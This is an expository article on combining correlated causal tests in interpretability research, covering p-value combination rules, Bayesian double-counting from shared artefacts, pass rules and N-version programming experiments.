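Brown's approximation uses $C(\rho)/4$ in place of $\rho$. When $\rho$ is 0.5, $C(\rho)/4$ is only 0.45, so the approximate tail shrinks too quickly and the p-values are too small. For two-sided p-values, which count changes in either direction, the covariance depends mainly on $\rho^2$, and the corresponding value is only 0.25. This probably explains why Zhang and Wu found the problem especially severe for two-sided tests.

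Xi and Wang state a theorem that contradicts these simulations. According to the theorem, Brown's correction does not produce too many false positives at any threshold if the tests are positively correlated. They simulated only the 0.05 threshold, where Zhang and Wu also found Brown's correction accurate. The tail calculation supports Zhang and Wu's results at stricter thresholds.

Zhang and Wu's solution also uses the skewness and kurtosis of $T$, which describe its asymmetry and the weight of its tails. It controlled false positives at every threshold they tried. For a few tests on one head, a researcher could also simulate the null distribution by reversing the sign of all four drops on randomly chosen prompts. This removes any average effect and preserves the dependence between the tests, if the drops would be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. The simulation needs no new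 model runs, but reaching a p-value of 0.00035 takes about 2,900 rounds of random reversals.

### Rules that don't need the correlation

Other rules don't require an estimate of the correlation. The *Cauchy combination* transforms each p-value and takes the average:

$$M=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tan\big[(0.5-p_i)\pi\big],\qquad p_{\text{comb}}=\frac12-\frac{\arctan M}{\pi}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, each transformed p-value has a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of $k$ independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one. The average of $k$ identical copies also has this distribution. The rule is therefore exact for independent tests and for one test repeated, and approximate for degrees of dependence in between.

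The *harmonic mean p-value* is

$$p_{\text{HM}}=\frac{k}{\sum_i 1/p_i}.$$

Small values of the harmonic mean p-value can serve as approximate p-values. Fang, Chang and colleagues (2021) show in *Heavy-tailed distribution for combining dependent p-values with asymptotic robustness* that it is nearly equivalent to the Cauchy combination when the p-values are small. Both methods give far more weight to the smallest p-value than Fisher's method does. A p-value of $10^{-6}$ contributes three times as much as one of 0.01 to Fisher's sum, but 10,000 times as much to the sum of reciprocals in the harmonic mean.

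The table applies the rules to three sets of four p-values. *Bonferroni's method* multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests.

| Rule | 0.05 four times | 0.001, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.001, 0.5, 0.5, 0.999 | What it assumes about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.0023 | 0.021 | 0.035 | Independence |
| Brown, $\rho=0.8$ | 0.040 | 0.095 | 0.12 | Normal test statistics with known correlations |
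| Cauchy | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.5 | Pairwise normal test statistics and a small threshold |
| Harmonic mean | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.004 | Pairwise normal test statistics and a small threshold |
| Bonferroni | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.004 | Nothing |

The Cauchy combination and the harmonic mean give 0.05 for four p-values of 0.05, even if the tests are independent and Fisher's 0.0023 is correct. They are robust to dependence because this kind of agreement does not lower their combined p-value. They are therefore of little use to a researcher who wants to know how much the agreement of four tests adds.

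A p-value close to 1 can offset very small p-values in the Cauchy combination, as 0.999 cancels 0.001 in the table's third case. Fang and colleagues found the same effect in a genetic study, where one gene had a harmonic mean p-value of 0.00095 but a Cauchy p-value of 0.9999. In causal tests, a one-sided p-value will be close to 1 if ablation reliably raises the logit difference, as it can when backup components overcompensate. Fang and colleagues suggest replacing every p-value above 0.99 with 0.99, which keeps the effect small.

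The guarantees for both rules hold only as the threshold approaches zero. In Fang and colleagues' simulations with up to 1,000 tests, the harmonic mean's false positive rate was at most 1.5 times the intended rate, for example 0.015 instead of 0.01. The excess grows with the number of tests, so it is probably small for four. Vovk and Wang's 2020 correction makes the harmonic mean valid under any dependence, but it multiplies the result by up to $e\log k$ for $k$ tests. For four tests this factor is 3.8, hardly better than Bonferroni's 4.

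Gui and colleagues question whether the heavy-tailed rules are worth using. They prove that, for normal test statistics that are not perfectly correlated, the rules become equivalent to Bonferroni's method in the same limit that guarantees their validity. The table's second case shows this equivalence. The rules did have a clear advantage in simulations with t-distributed test statistics, whose extreme values tend to occur together. Gui and colleagues expect such strong dependence when researchers apply several methods to one data set, as they do in causal tests, but have no proof that the rules are valid in that case.

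Averaging *e-values* is valid under any dependence between the tests. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a fair bet of 1 against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, such a bet pays 20 or more at most 5% of the time, so an e-value of 20 is significant at the 0.05 level. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whatever the correlations.

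Four e-values of 20 average to 20, so here too the agreement adds nothing. If the tests are independent, the researcher can multiply the e-values instead and get 160,000. If the e-values all come from one test, multiplying them can greatly overstate the evidence. If the null hypothesis is true and the test's e-value is 20 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, its expected value is 1, the maximum for a valid e-value. The product of four copies is 160,000 with probability 0.05, so its expected value is 8,000.

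### Small p-values for the wrong hypothesis

All these rules deal with sampling error. The correlation $\rho$ measures whether two tests tend to overestimate or underestimate their averages together. The systematic errors from a bad baseline or corruption are constant for a given head, so they don't affect $\rho$.

Let $\theta$ be the drop that a flawless test would measure and $\beta$ the drop caused by the shared artefact. As the number of prompts grows, the test's average drop approaches $\theta+\beta$. The p-value is therefore for the null hypothesis $\theta+\beta=0$, but the researcher wants to test $\theta=0$. If the head contributes nothing but $\beta$ is positive, a small p-value correctly rejects $\theta+\beta=0$ even though $\theta=0$ is true.

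In the next table, $\theta=0$ and $\beta$ is a tenth of the standard deviation across prompts. Four tests share this artefact, their test statistics have a correlation of 0.8, and each $z$ equals its expected value of $0.1\sqrt n$.

| Prompts | $z$ | p-value of each test | Fisher | Brown | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.065 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.00019 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
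| 1,600 | 4 | 0.000032 | $1.3\times10^{-14}$ | 0.0000068 | 0.000032 |

Brown's correction and the Cauchy combination prevent the enormous exaggeration in the Fisher column, but the p-values still shrink, and with enough prompts every rule gives overwhelming evidence for a head that does nothing. Bonferroni's method only multiplies the p-value by 4, and the average of four e-values would grow without limit if each one did.

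Making the tests statistically independent doesn't fix a shared flaw in the prompts either. Suppose the researcher gives each of the four tests its own 1,600 prompts, with no runs in common. The tests' chance errors are then independent, and Fisher's method gives a correct p-value for its null hypothesis. But if all 6,400 prompts have the same flaw, the combined p-value is still about $10^{-14}$ and the role claim is still false.

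Component $P$ is an extreme case. Its measured effect of 2 comes entirely from the reversed order of the names. The standard deviation is 1 across 100 prompts, so $z$ is still 20. This is excellent evidence that putting the exchanged prompt's activation into $P$ changes the output, but it is no evidence for the role claim.

An artefact can also hide a component's real role. If the component has the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts, adding more prompts will not produce a small p-value.

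Testing for a minimum effect instead of zero also removes trivial findings. Most heads have some effect on the output, so a researcher with enough prompts can reject a null hypothesis of exactly zero for almost any head. Changing the null hypothesis to "the average drop is at most 0.1" prevents this, but an artefact that causes a drop of 0.2 would still pass.

The only fix is to include the artefact in the null hypothesis. A researcher who knew $\beta$ could test whether the average drop exceeds $\beta$ instead of zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the trained network with randomised copies, which does something similar, but only to the extent that the artefact affects both equally.

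### Certified interventional fidelity

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, builds this dependence on the null hypothesis into the definition of a score. The framework applies to interpretability experiments in which a researcher intervenes on a model and averages the results. Before the experiment, the researcher declares a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and a distribution $\Pi$ of interventions. If $Y(X,I)$ is the score, between 0 and 1, for intervention $I$ on input $X$, the quantity to estimate is

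$$\mu=\mathbb E_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal D\times\Pi}\big[Y(X,I)\big].$$

The framework then puts an interval around $\mu$. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, which remain valid even if the researcher checks the results after every prompt and stops when they look good. The tighter version comes from the same kind of betting as e-values. For every candidate value $m$ of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each result by

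$$1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m),$$

where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier results. If $m$ is the true average, the expected multiplier is 1, so the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The 95% confidence sequence therefore contains every $m$ for which the capital is still below 20.

One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much the answer depends on $\Pi$. The model is a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and the explanation is a compressed version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. An intervention replaces some of the retained units' activations with their values from another image. The score is the fraction of interventions after which the two networks make the same prediction.

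When each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, a network compressed with one method scored 0.984, and 93 samples were enough to certify a score of at least 0.90. When the chance was 50%, the same network scored 0.559, with a margin of 0.046 after 5,000 samples. Both estimates are valid, but each measures the network's fidelity only at that replacement rate. The certificate from the 10% test is statistically sound, but it supports only a claim about mild interventions.

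With enough prompts, the framework would likewise give a narrow interval for component $P$'s denoising score around 0.33 with the exchanged names and around 0 with the matched corruption. The intervals don't conflict because they refer to different populations of interventions. Only the matched corruption isolates the information in the role claim.

Asiaee also applies the framework to IOI in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 3 to 13 heads. Restoring a circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the behaviour on average. After 2,000 samples, the betting intervals had margins of about 0.005. The three Name Movers alone recovered 96.4%, and 110 samples were enough to certify that they recover at least 90%. This is expected because their clean activations already contain the right name, so the score gives no information about how the earlier heads found it.

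Asiaee distinguishes *estimation*, measuring the declared quantity accurately, from *identification*, choosing a quantity that answers the causal question. The framework addresses only estimation. Asiaee recommends reporting the score for several intervention distributions, such as weak and strong ones. This would expose an artefact that depends on how many activations the researcher replaces, but not one that comes from the ABC prompts if every distribution draws its replacement values from those prompts.

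## How does naive Bayesian updating count the same evidence more than once?

A researcher can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable a role claim is, which a p-value doesn't measure. The calculation requires the claim's probability before testing and how often each test passes for true and false claims. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), two methods of causal testing together provide stronger evidence than observation alone, but no published paper appears to have used Bayes' rule to combine causal tests on a component while allowing for a shared artefact. The methods below come from statistics and the philosophy of science.

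### When likelihood ratios multiply

If $H$ is the role claim and $E$ a test result, Bayes' rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. For two results it becomes

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,H)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\neg H)}.$$

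Naive updating multiplies the two tests' separate likelihood ratios, without conditioning the second on the first result, $E_1$. This is correct if the results are independent given that the claim is true, and also independent given that it is false. They don't have to be independent overall, and usually won't be, because two good tests will usually agree.

In a constructed example, a researcher assigns a prior probability of 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) to a claim about a head's role. Each test passes with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. One pass raises the probability to 0.31. Multiplying the ratios from four passes, as if the tests were independent, gives a combined ratio of $4^4=256$ and a probability of 0.97.

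If the four passes were one result copied four times, the correct likelihood ratio would still be 4 and the probability 0.31. The naive calculation would have counted the same evidence four times. Tests that share an artefact are a less extreme case, but they can produce a stranger result.

### Four tests with a shared artefact

Suppose that when the claim is false, a shared artefact occurs with probability 0.15 and makes every test pass. Without the artefact, each test passes independently with probability 0.059. The overall pass rate for a false claim is still

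$$0.15+0.85\times0.059=0.2,$$

so a researcher who measured each test's error rate separately would notice nothing unusual. If the claim is true, the tests pass independently with probability 0.8, as before.

| Passes, with no failures | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Naive posterior | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.153 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
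| 3 | 0.51 | 0.150 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.150 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.150 | 0.99999 | 0.07 |

The claim is less probable after four passes than after one. If the claim is false, the chance that the artefact is present is 75% after the first pass and 98% after the second. From then on, a false claim almost always passes the next test, while a true claim still fails one test in five. Each further pass is therefore slightly more likely if the claim is false, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. After nine passes, the claim's probability has fallen below the original 0.1.

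The fall depends partly on the assumption that the artefact has no effect when the claim is true. Suppose the artefact also occurs with probability 0.15 for true claims and makes every test pass, while the overall pass rate for true claims stays at 0.8. After four passes, the probability that the claim is true is then 0.25 instead of 0.23. With more passes, it falls towards the prior of 0.1, but never below it.

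Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in police line-ups. They took witness error rates from an experiment in which 52% of witnesses picked a guilty suspect and about 13% would have picked an innocent one. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from 50%, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. They compare this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court that voted unanimously to condemn a defendant had to acquit him.

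The effective number of tests doesn't predict this fall. When the claim is false, the errors of any two tests have a correlation of 0.71, which makes four tests equivalent to 1.28 independent ones. Raising the single-test likelihood ratio to that power gives a combined ratio of $4^{1.28}\approx5.9$ and a posterior of 0.40, well above the correct 0.23. The posterior depends on the probability that all four tests pass together, which the correlation between pairs doesn't determine.

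### Why more tests can't remove the limit

Let $q$ be the probability of the artefact when the claim is false. Whenever the artefact occurs, all $k$ tests pass, so

$$P(k\text{ passes}\mid\neg H)\ge q.$$

The probability of $k$ passes for a true claim is at most 1. The likelihood ratio therefore has a ceiling:

$$\frac{P(k\text{ passes}\mid H)}{P(k\text{ passes}\mid\neg H)}\le\frac1q.$$

With $q=0.15$ the ceiling is about 6.7, however many tests the researcher runs and even if the tests never miss a true claim. From a prior of 0.1, the posterior can't exceed about 0.43. Reaching 0.95 would take a likelihood ratio of 171, which requires an artefact rate below 0.6%.

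The ceiling matters even for very rare failures. In cryptography, a standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number with probability at most one in four per round, so in theory 64 rounds reduce the risk to at most $2^{-128}$. However, Gunn and colleagues estimate a probability of $2.6\times10^{-13}$ that a random memory error within a month will make the program accept every number. Further rounds don't reduce this probability, which is more than $2^{80}$ times the intended risk.

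### The artefact as a common cause

A small graph shows why the naive calculation fails. Each arrow runs from a cause to a test result.

```
               role claim
          ↙     ↙     ↘     ↘
     test 1  test 2  test 3  test 4
          ↖     ↖     ↗     ↗
             shared artefact
```

The truth of the role claim affects all four results, and so does the artefact. Conditioning on whether the role claim is true removes the dependence it creates among the results, but not the dependence the artefact creates. The results become independent only when the researcher also conditions on whether the artefact is present. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, makes the same point about sources whose reliability depends on a shared factor.

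The artefact in the graph can stand for the failure of any assumption that the tests have in common. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, lists three for activation patching:

- the targeted components account for all the causal pathways
- patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits
- the metric reflects the causal property of interest

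### Two baselines with independent artefacts

Now suppose the researcher runs two of the four tests with one baseline and two with another. Each baseline has its own artefact, with the same probability of 0.15, and the two artefacts occur independently.

```
               role claim
          ↙     ↙     ↘     ↘
     test 1  test 2  test 3  test 4
          ↖  ↗            ↖  ↗
       artefact of     artefact of
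       baseline 1      baseline 2
```

If the claim is false, both tests on one baseline pass with probability 0.153. All four pass with probability $0.153^2=0.0234$, and the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.8^4}{0.0234}=17.5.$$

The posterior is 0.66, compared with 0.23 when all four tests share one baseline. The ceiling rises from $1/q$ to $1/q^2$, or about 44, which would allow a posterior of up to 0.83.

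Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first test on each baseline. Two passes, one per baseline, have a likelihood ratio of 16 and give a posterior of 0.64. A second pass on each baseline raises the posterior only to 0.66.

The calculation assumes that the two baselines' artefacts are independent. But two baselines may use the same ABC prompts or, like zero and mean ablation in some models, insert nearly the same vector. If each artefact still has a probability of 0.15, but the probability of one given the other is 0.5, the posterior after four passes drops from 0.66 to 0.38.

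### When a shared error hides a real role

The same error can also make a true claim seem less probable than it should. Suppose that when the claim is true, a backup component takes over with probability 0.15 and makes every test fail. Otherwise each test passes with probability 0.94, which keeps the overall pass rate at 0.8. If the claim is false, each test passes independently with probability 0.2.

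Each failure on its own has a likelihood ratio of $0.2/0.8=1/4$. Four failures, naively multiplied, reduce the probability of the claim from 0.1 to 0.0004. The correct likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.15+0.85\times0.059^4}{0.8^4}=0.37,$$

which gives a posterior of 0.039. A single failure would have given 0.027, so the extra failures slightly help the claim. They suggest a backup, because tests of a false claim should pass occasionally. The likelihood ratio can never fall below 0.15, and the posterior can never fall below 0.016.

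The naive figure also makes the mistake hard to correct. Suppose the researcher later runs an independent test that isn't affected by backups, and its result multiplies the odds by 100. The correct posterior rises to 0.80, but the naive one rises only to 0.04, so the researcher would still reject a claim that is probably true.

### Treating the artefact as an unknown

A *hierarchical model* includes the artefact as an unknown and updates its probability along with that of the claim. In the one-baseline example, four passes have three possible explanations:

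| Explanation | Prior | Probability of four passes | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.100 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| The claim is false and the artefact is present | 0.135 | 1 | 0.77 |
| The claim is false and there is no artefact | 0.765 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |

The posterior for each explanation is its prior times the probability of four passes under that explanation, divided by the sum of these products. Naive updating has no row for the artefact. It treats each pass of a false claim as an independent accident, so it assigns a very low probability to four passes.

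The answer depends heavily on the assumed artefact rate. In the next table, a single test's pass rate is 0.8 for true claims and 0.2 for false ones in every row.

| Artefact rate if the claim is false | Posterior after four passes, one baseline | Posterior after four passes, two baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
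| 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

With one baseline, the posterior can be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.97, and measuring each test's error rate separately can't narrow that range. Splitting the tests makes the posterior less sensitive to an assumption that the researcher may have little evidence for, but it still varies a good deal.

The upper level of the model represents uncertainty about the artefact rate. For a single component, only the average rate matters. If the pass rate without the artefact stays at 0.059, a researcher who thinks rates of 0.05 and 0.25 are equally likely should get the same answer as one who is sure the rate is 0.15. The upper level becomes useful when many components share the same unknown rate, because results on some of them can then inform the estimate for others.

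Suppose the researcher starts with an estimate of 0.15 and gives it the weight of 20 observations, as if 3 of 20 earlier components had shown the artefact. The researcher then runs the four tests on 100 components known not to have the role. Four passes on such a component almost certainly indicate the artefact. If it appears on $x$ of them, the new estimate is

$$\hat q=\frac{3+x}{120}.$$

If $x=0$, the estimate drops to 0.025, and four passes on the head under study now give a posterior of 0.65. If $x=5$, they give 0.41. If $x=15$, the estimate stays at 0.15 and the posterior at 0.23.

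This only works if the known negatives are as susceptible to the artefact as the head under study, which may not hold for early token positions. Validating the tests against another method has its own risk. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) show in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that agreement with a second instrument can reduce confidence in the first when the second is itself probably unreliable and the two agree on something implausible.

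Estimating the artefact rate may be impossible without known negatives. If the artefact makes each test pass with probability 0.8 instead of always, a false claim with the artefact produces the same pattern of results as a true claim, and more tests on that baseline cannot tell them apart. The model will still return a posterior, but the researcher's assumptions alone will determine how it divides probability between the two explanations.

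Real artefacts also vary in strength. Gunn and colleagues considered a model in which the bias can take any value, but found that its results depend heavily on the assumed distribution of the bias. They lacked the data to choose a distribution, so they kept the simple model, in which a serious failure is either present or absent. Researchers who study ablation also lack the data to choose a distribution.

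### Does more varied evidence always confirm more?

The two-baseline calculation is an instance of what philosophers call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann showed that this isn't always true and developed the argument in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*.

In the simplest version of their model, an instrument is reliable with probability $r$ and then always reports the truth. Otherwise it reports at random and gives a positive result with probability $a$, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positive reports from separate instruments confirm more than two from one instrument only if

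$$(1-r)(1-a)<\tfrac12.$$

If both $r$ and $a$ are 0.2, the left side is 0.64, and a single instrument does better. An instrument that produces reports at random would rarely give two positive ones, so the second positive report is good evidence that the instrument is reliable. Reports from two separate instruments are weaker evidence of reliability, because each instrument has reported only once.

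This reasoning assumes that an unreliable instrument gives a new random answer each time, but Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science are more often systematically biased. His example is a researcher who calculates the same correlation twice from the same data. The second calculation must agree with the first, even if the correlation is misleading, so it adds no evidence.

With a prior of 0.1 and both $r$ and $a$ at 0.2, the two models give these posteriors:

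| An unreliable instrument | One positive report | Two from one instrument | Two from separate instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers at random | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| has a fixed bias | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Claveau's version suits causal tests better, because noising a head twice on the same prompt pairs gives the same number. If the bias is fixed, two fully independent sources always provide more confirmation than a single source used twice.

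The thesis can still fail when sources are only partly independent. If both sources are probably biased towards positive reports, a second positive report, from the other source, can count as evidence that both are biased. In Claveau's model, this requires each source to be at least 82% likely to be unreliable. He suggests that we might read the result as a warning against very weak sources rather than a refutation of the thesis.

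Claveau and Grenier (2019), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that this defence doesn't generalise. They distinguished between using a different source and testing a different consequence of the hypothesis. In one example, the prior is 0.5 and the source is 75% likely to be reliable. An unreliable source has a 33% chance of being biased towards positive reports. Each consequence occurs 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false.

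One positive report raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.79. A second positive report from the same source about the same consequence leaves it at 0.79, but one about a different consequence lowers it to 0.67. Even a true hypothesis would rarely produce both consequences, so a biased source becomes the more likely explanation. If two independent sources report on the two consequences, the formula gives 0.93 with the same numbers.

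A researcher who knocks out a head and then checks a different prediction of the same role claim varies the consequence being tested, but may keep the same baseline. If both predictions are unlikely to hold even for a true claim, and the baseline could produce both effects, two successes can be less convincing than one. This isn't a reason to test fewer predictions, since Claveau and Grenier found that varied evidence helps for most combinations of their model's parameters. They accept that varied evidence helps as a rule of thumb with exceptions, and warn that the share of combinations in which the rule fails isn't the probability that it will fail in practice.

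These models still assume that a reliable instrument never makes a mistake, whereas causal tests can miss a true role even without an artefact. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) allows for random error in reliable instruments and for bias that doesn't fully determine the result. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, conclude from this work that the meaning of consistent results depends on how one models unreliability. For the four passes on one baseline, the posterior is 0.23 if the artefact makes every test pass, but 0.43 if it makes each test pass with probability 0.8, with the same artefact rate and the same overall pass rates.

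## Does requiring more tests to pass protect against shared errors?

Researchers who don't want to assign probabilities to role claims and artefacts can use a pass rule, which accepts a claim if enough tests support it. With four tests, the *all-must-pass rule* requires all four to pass, and the *three-of-four rule* allows one failure. Requiring more passes is the more cautious choice when the tests' errors are independent.

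### The two rules with a shared artefact

In the Bayesian example, each test passes with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the errors are independent, the three-of-four rule accepts a false claim with probability

$$4\times0.2^3\times0.8+0.2^4=0.027,$$

and the all-must-pass rule does so with probability $0.2^4=0.0016$. A shared artefact that makes every test pass on 15% of false claims raises both figures to about 15%. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that one claim in ten is true.

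| Errors on false claims | Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Three of four | 82% | 2.7% | 77% |
| Independent | All four | 41% | 0.16% | 97% |
| Shared artefact | Three of four | 82% | 15.1% | 38% |
| Shared artefact | All four | 41% | 15.0% | 23% |

Suppose a researcher runs four tests that share an artefact on each of 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. Requiring a claim to pass all four tests, rather than at least three, rejects 41 of the 82 true claims that would have been accepted, but fewer than one of the 136 false ones. The artefact makes the same false claims pass every test, so nearly all the claims that pass exactly three tests are true.

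The result is less extreme if the artefact is weaker. Suppose it makes each test pass with probability 0.8 instead of always, and the overall pass rates stay the same. The three-of-four rule then accepts 12.6% of false claims and the all-must-pass rule accepts 6.2%. The stricter rule also halves the number of true claims accepted, so about 42% of accepted claims are true under either rule. Requiring another test to pass helps only if false claims with the artefact pass it less often than true claims do.

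### Shared errors on true claims

The 41% figure assumes that tests of a true claim err independently. If a backup component makes all four tests fail on 15% of true claims, and the overall pass rate stays at 0.8, the three-of-four rule accepts 83% of true claims and the all-must-pass rule 67%. The stricter rule now rejects a fifth of the true claims that the three-of-four rule accepts, instead of half, because many of the failures fall on claims that both rules reject. It still screens out almost no additional false claims if a shared artefact makes them pass the tests together.

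If the artefact instead makes every test pass on 15% of true claims as well as 15% of false ones, the two rules accept 80% and 44% of true claims respectively. If the four tests are copies of one test, both rules accept the same 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones.

### When only some tests share the artefact

A test without the artefact can block a false claim, but only if a single failed test is enough to reject the claim. The next table assumes that the tests outside the shared group err independently.

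| Tests that share the artefact | False claims accepted, three of four | False claims accepted, all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0.16% |
| Two | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| Three | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Four | 15.1% | 15.0% |

When three tests share one baseline and a fourth uses another, the three-of-four rule does no better than if all four shared the artefact, because three passes are enough even if the fourth test fails. Under the all-must-pass rule, a failure on the fourth test is enough for rejection, which cuts false acceptances to 3.0%. However, a failure on any one of the other three is also enough, even though those tests largely repeat one another.

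### Programs that failed together

Software engineers had the same problem with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the programs and takes a majority vote. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

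Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, which differed between programs so that the screening wouldn't filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

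The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where independence would predict fewer than one. On two inputs, eight failed together.

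Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. Program 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and programs 12 and 14, both from California, failed on all of them too. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

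Voting still helped. The published counts imply that an average program failed 702 times in a million and an average three-program majority about 37 times. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed about once in a million. All three programs in an average trio failed together only 1.1 times in a million, so a rule that went wrong only when all three did would have been about 33 times safer than a majority vote. With independent failures, it would have been about 7,000 times safer. The students' faults therefore affected some programs but not others, whereas the artefact in the example affects every test. How much it helps to require more passes depends on whether shared errors affect some of the tests or all of them.

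### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, objected that Knight and Leveson had measured their own "casual programming process". He had helped develop N-version programming and considered the method to include strict rules for isolating the teams and controlling their communication. Other critics, mostly his former students, thought 200 acceptance cases were too few and a short student program was too small a problem.

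In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance cases, which only screened programs for the experiment. The programs' average failure rate of 0.0007 was lower than in any of the critics' experiments that had reported one. Knight and Leveson had kept their programmers apart much as the critics had, some of them by 3,000 miles. They agreed that their procedure was not good enough for life-critical software, but asked for data showing that a better one would remove the correlation.

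Some data already suggested otherwise. A NASA-led group had collected 20 programs, written under a method close to the critics' own, and again found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to that group, and he and Knight both co-wrote the 1991 paper with Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues.

Another objection was to counting two programs as failing together when they gave different wrong answers on the same input, since a voter can notice the disagreement and withhold a result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed, and that voting on each output separately gave the same results as before. The objection is even weaker for causal tests with a pass or fail verdict, because two tests that are wrong about the same claim must give the same wrong verdict.

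The critics may be right that a more disciplined process would produce fewer coincident failures. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence didn't hold for their problem, and they left open whether the result extends to other programs. Their failure rates can't serve as estimates for tests on attention heads, but their experiment shows that writing programs separately is not enough to justify multiplying error rates.

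*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. It counted 429 coincident failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs used the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that encloses them. This mistake appeared across programming languages and across agents from different companies. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, so voting was much better at removing faults unique to one program than faults that several shared.

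### Why separately made tests can still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how coincident failures can arise even if nobody copies anyone else. Let $w(x)$ be the proportion of all the programs people might write that fail on input $x$. If two programs are chosen independently, the probability that both fail on a random input is

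$$\mathbb E[w^2]=(\mathbb E[w])^2+\operatorname{Var}(w).$$

The first term is the probability of coincident failure if programs fail independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail, so any difference in difficulty between inputs makes coincident failures more common.

For causal tests, components take the place of inputs. In the example with a shared artefact, the proportion of tests that wrongly pass a false claim is 1 for 15% of false claims and 0.059 for the rest. This proportion has mean 0.2 and variance 0.113, so two tests both pass a false claim with probability $0.2^2+0.113=0.153$.

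Eckhardt and Lee's formula for a majority vote among $N$ programs, with $N$ odd, is

$$P_N=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{j=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom Nj w^j(1-w)^{N-j}\right].$$

As $N$ grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all programs fail. Adding tests can therefore make a majority rule worse. Suppose a third of false claims have an artefact, and each test accepts these with probability 0.6 and never accepts other false claims. One test then accepts 20% of false claims, a majority of three accepts 21.6%, and a majority of a very large number of tests accepts 33%. Requiring every test to pass does much better here, accepting 4.3% with four tests, because false claims with the artefact pass each test less often than true claims do.

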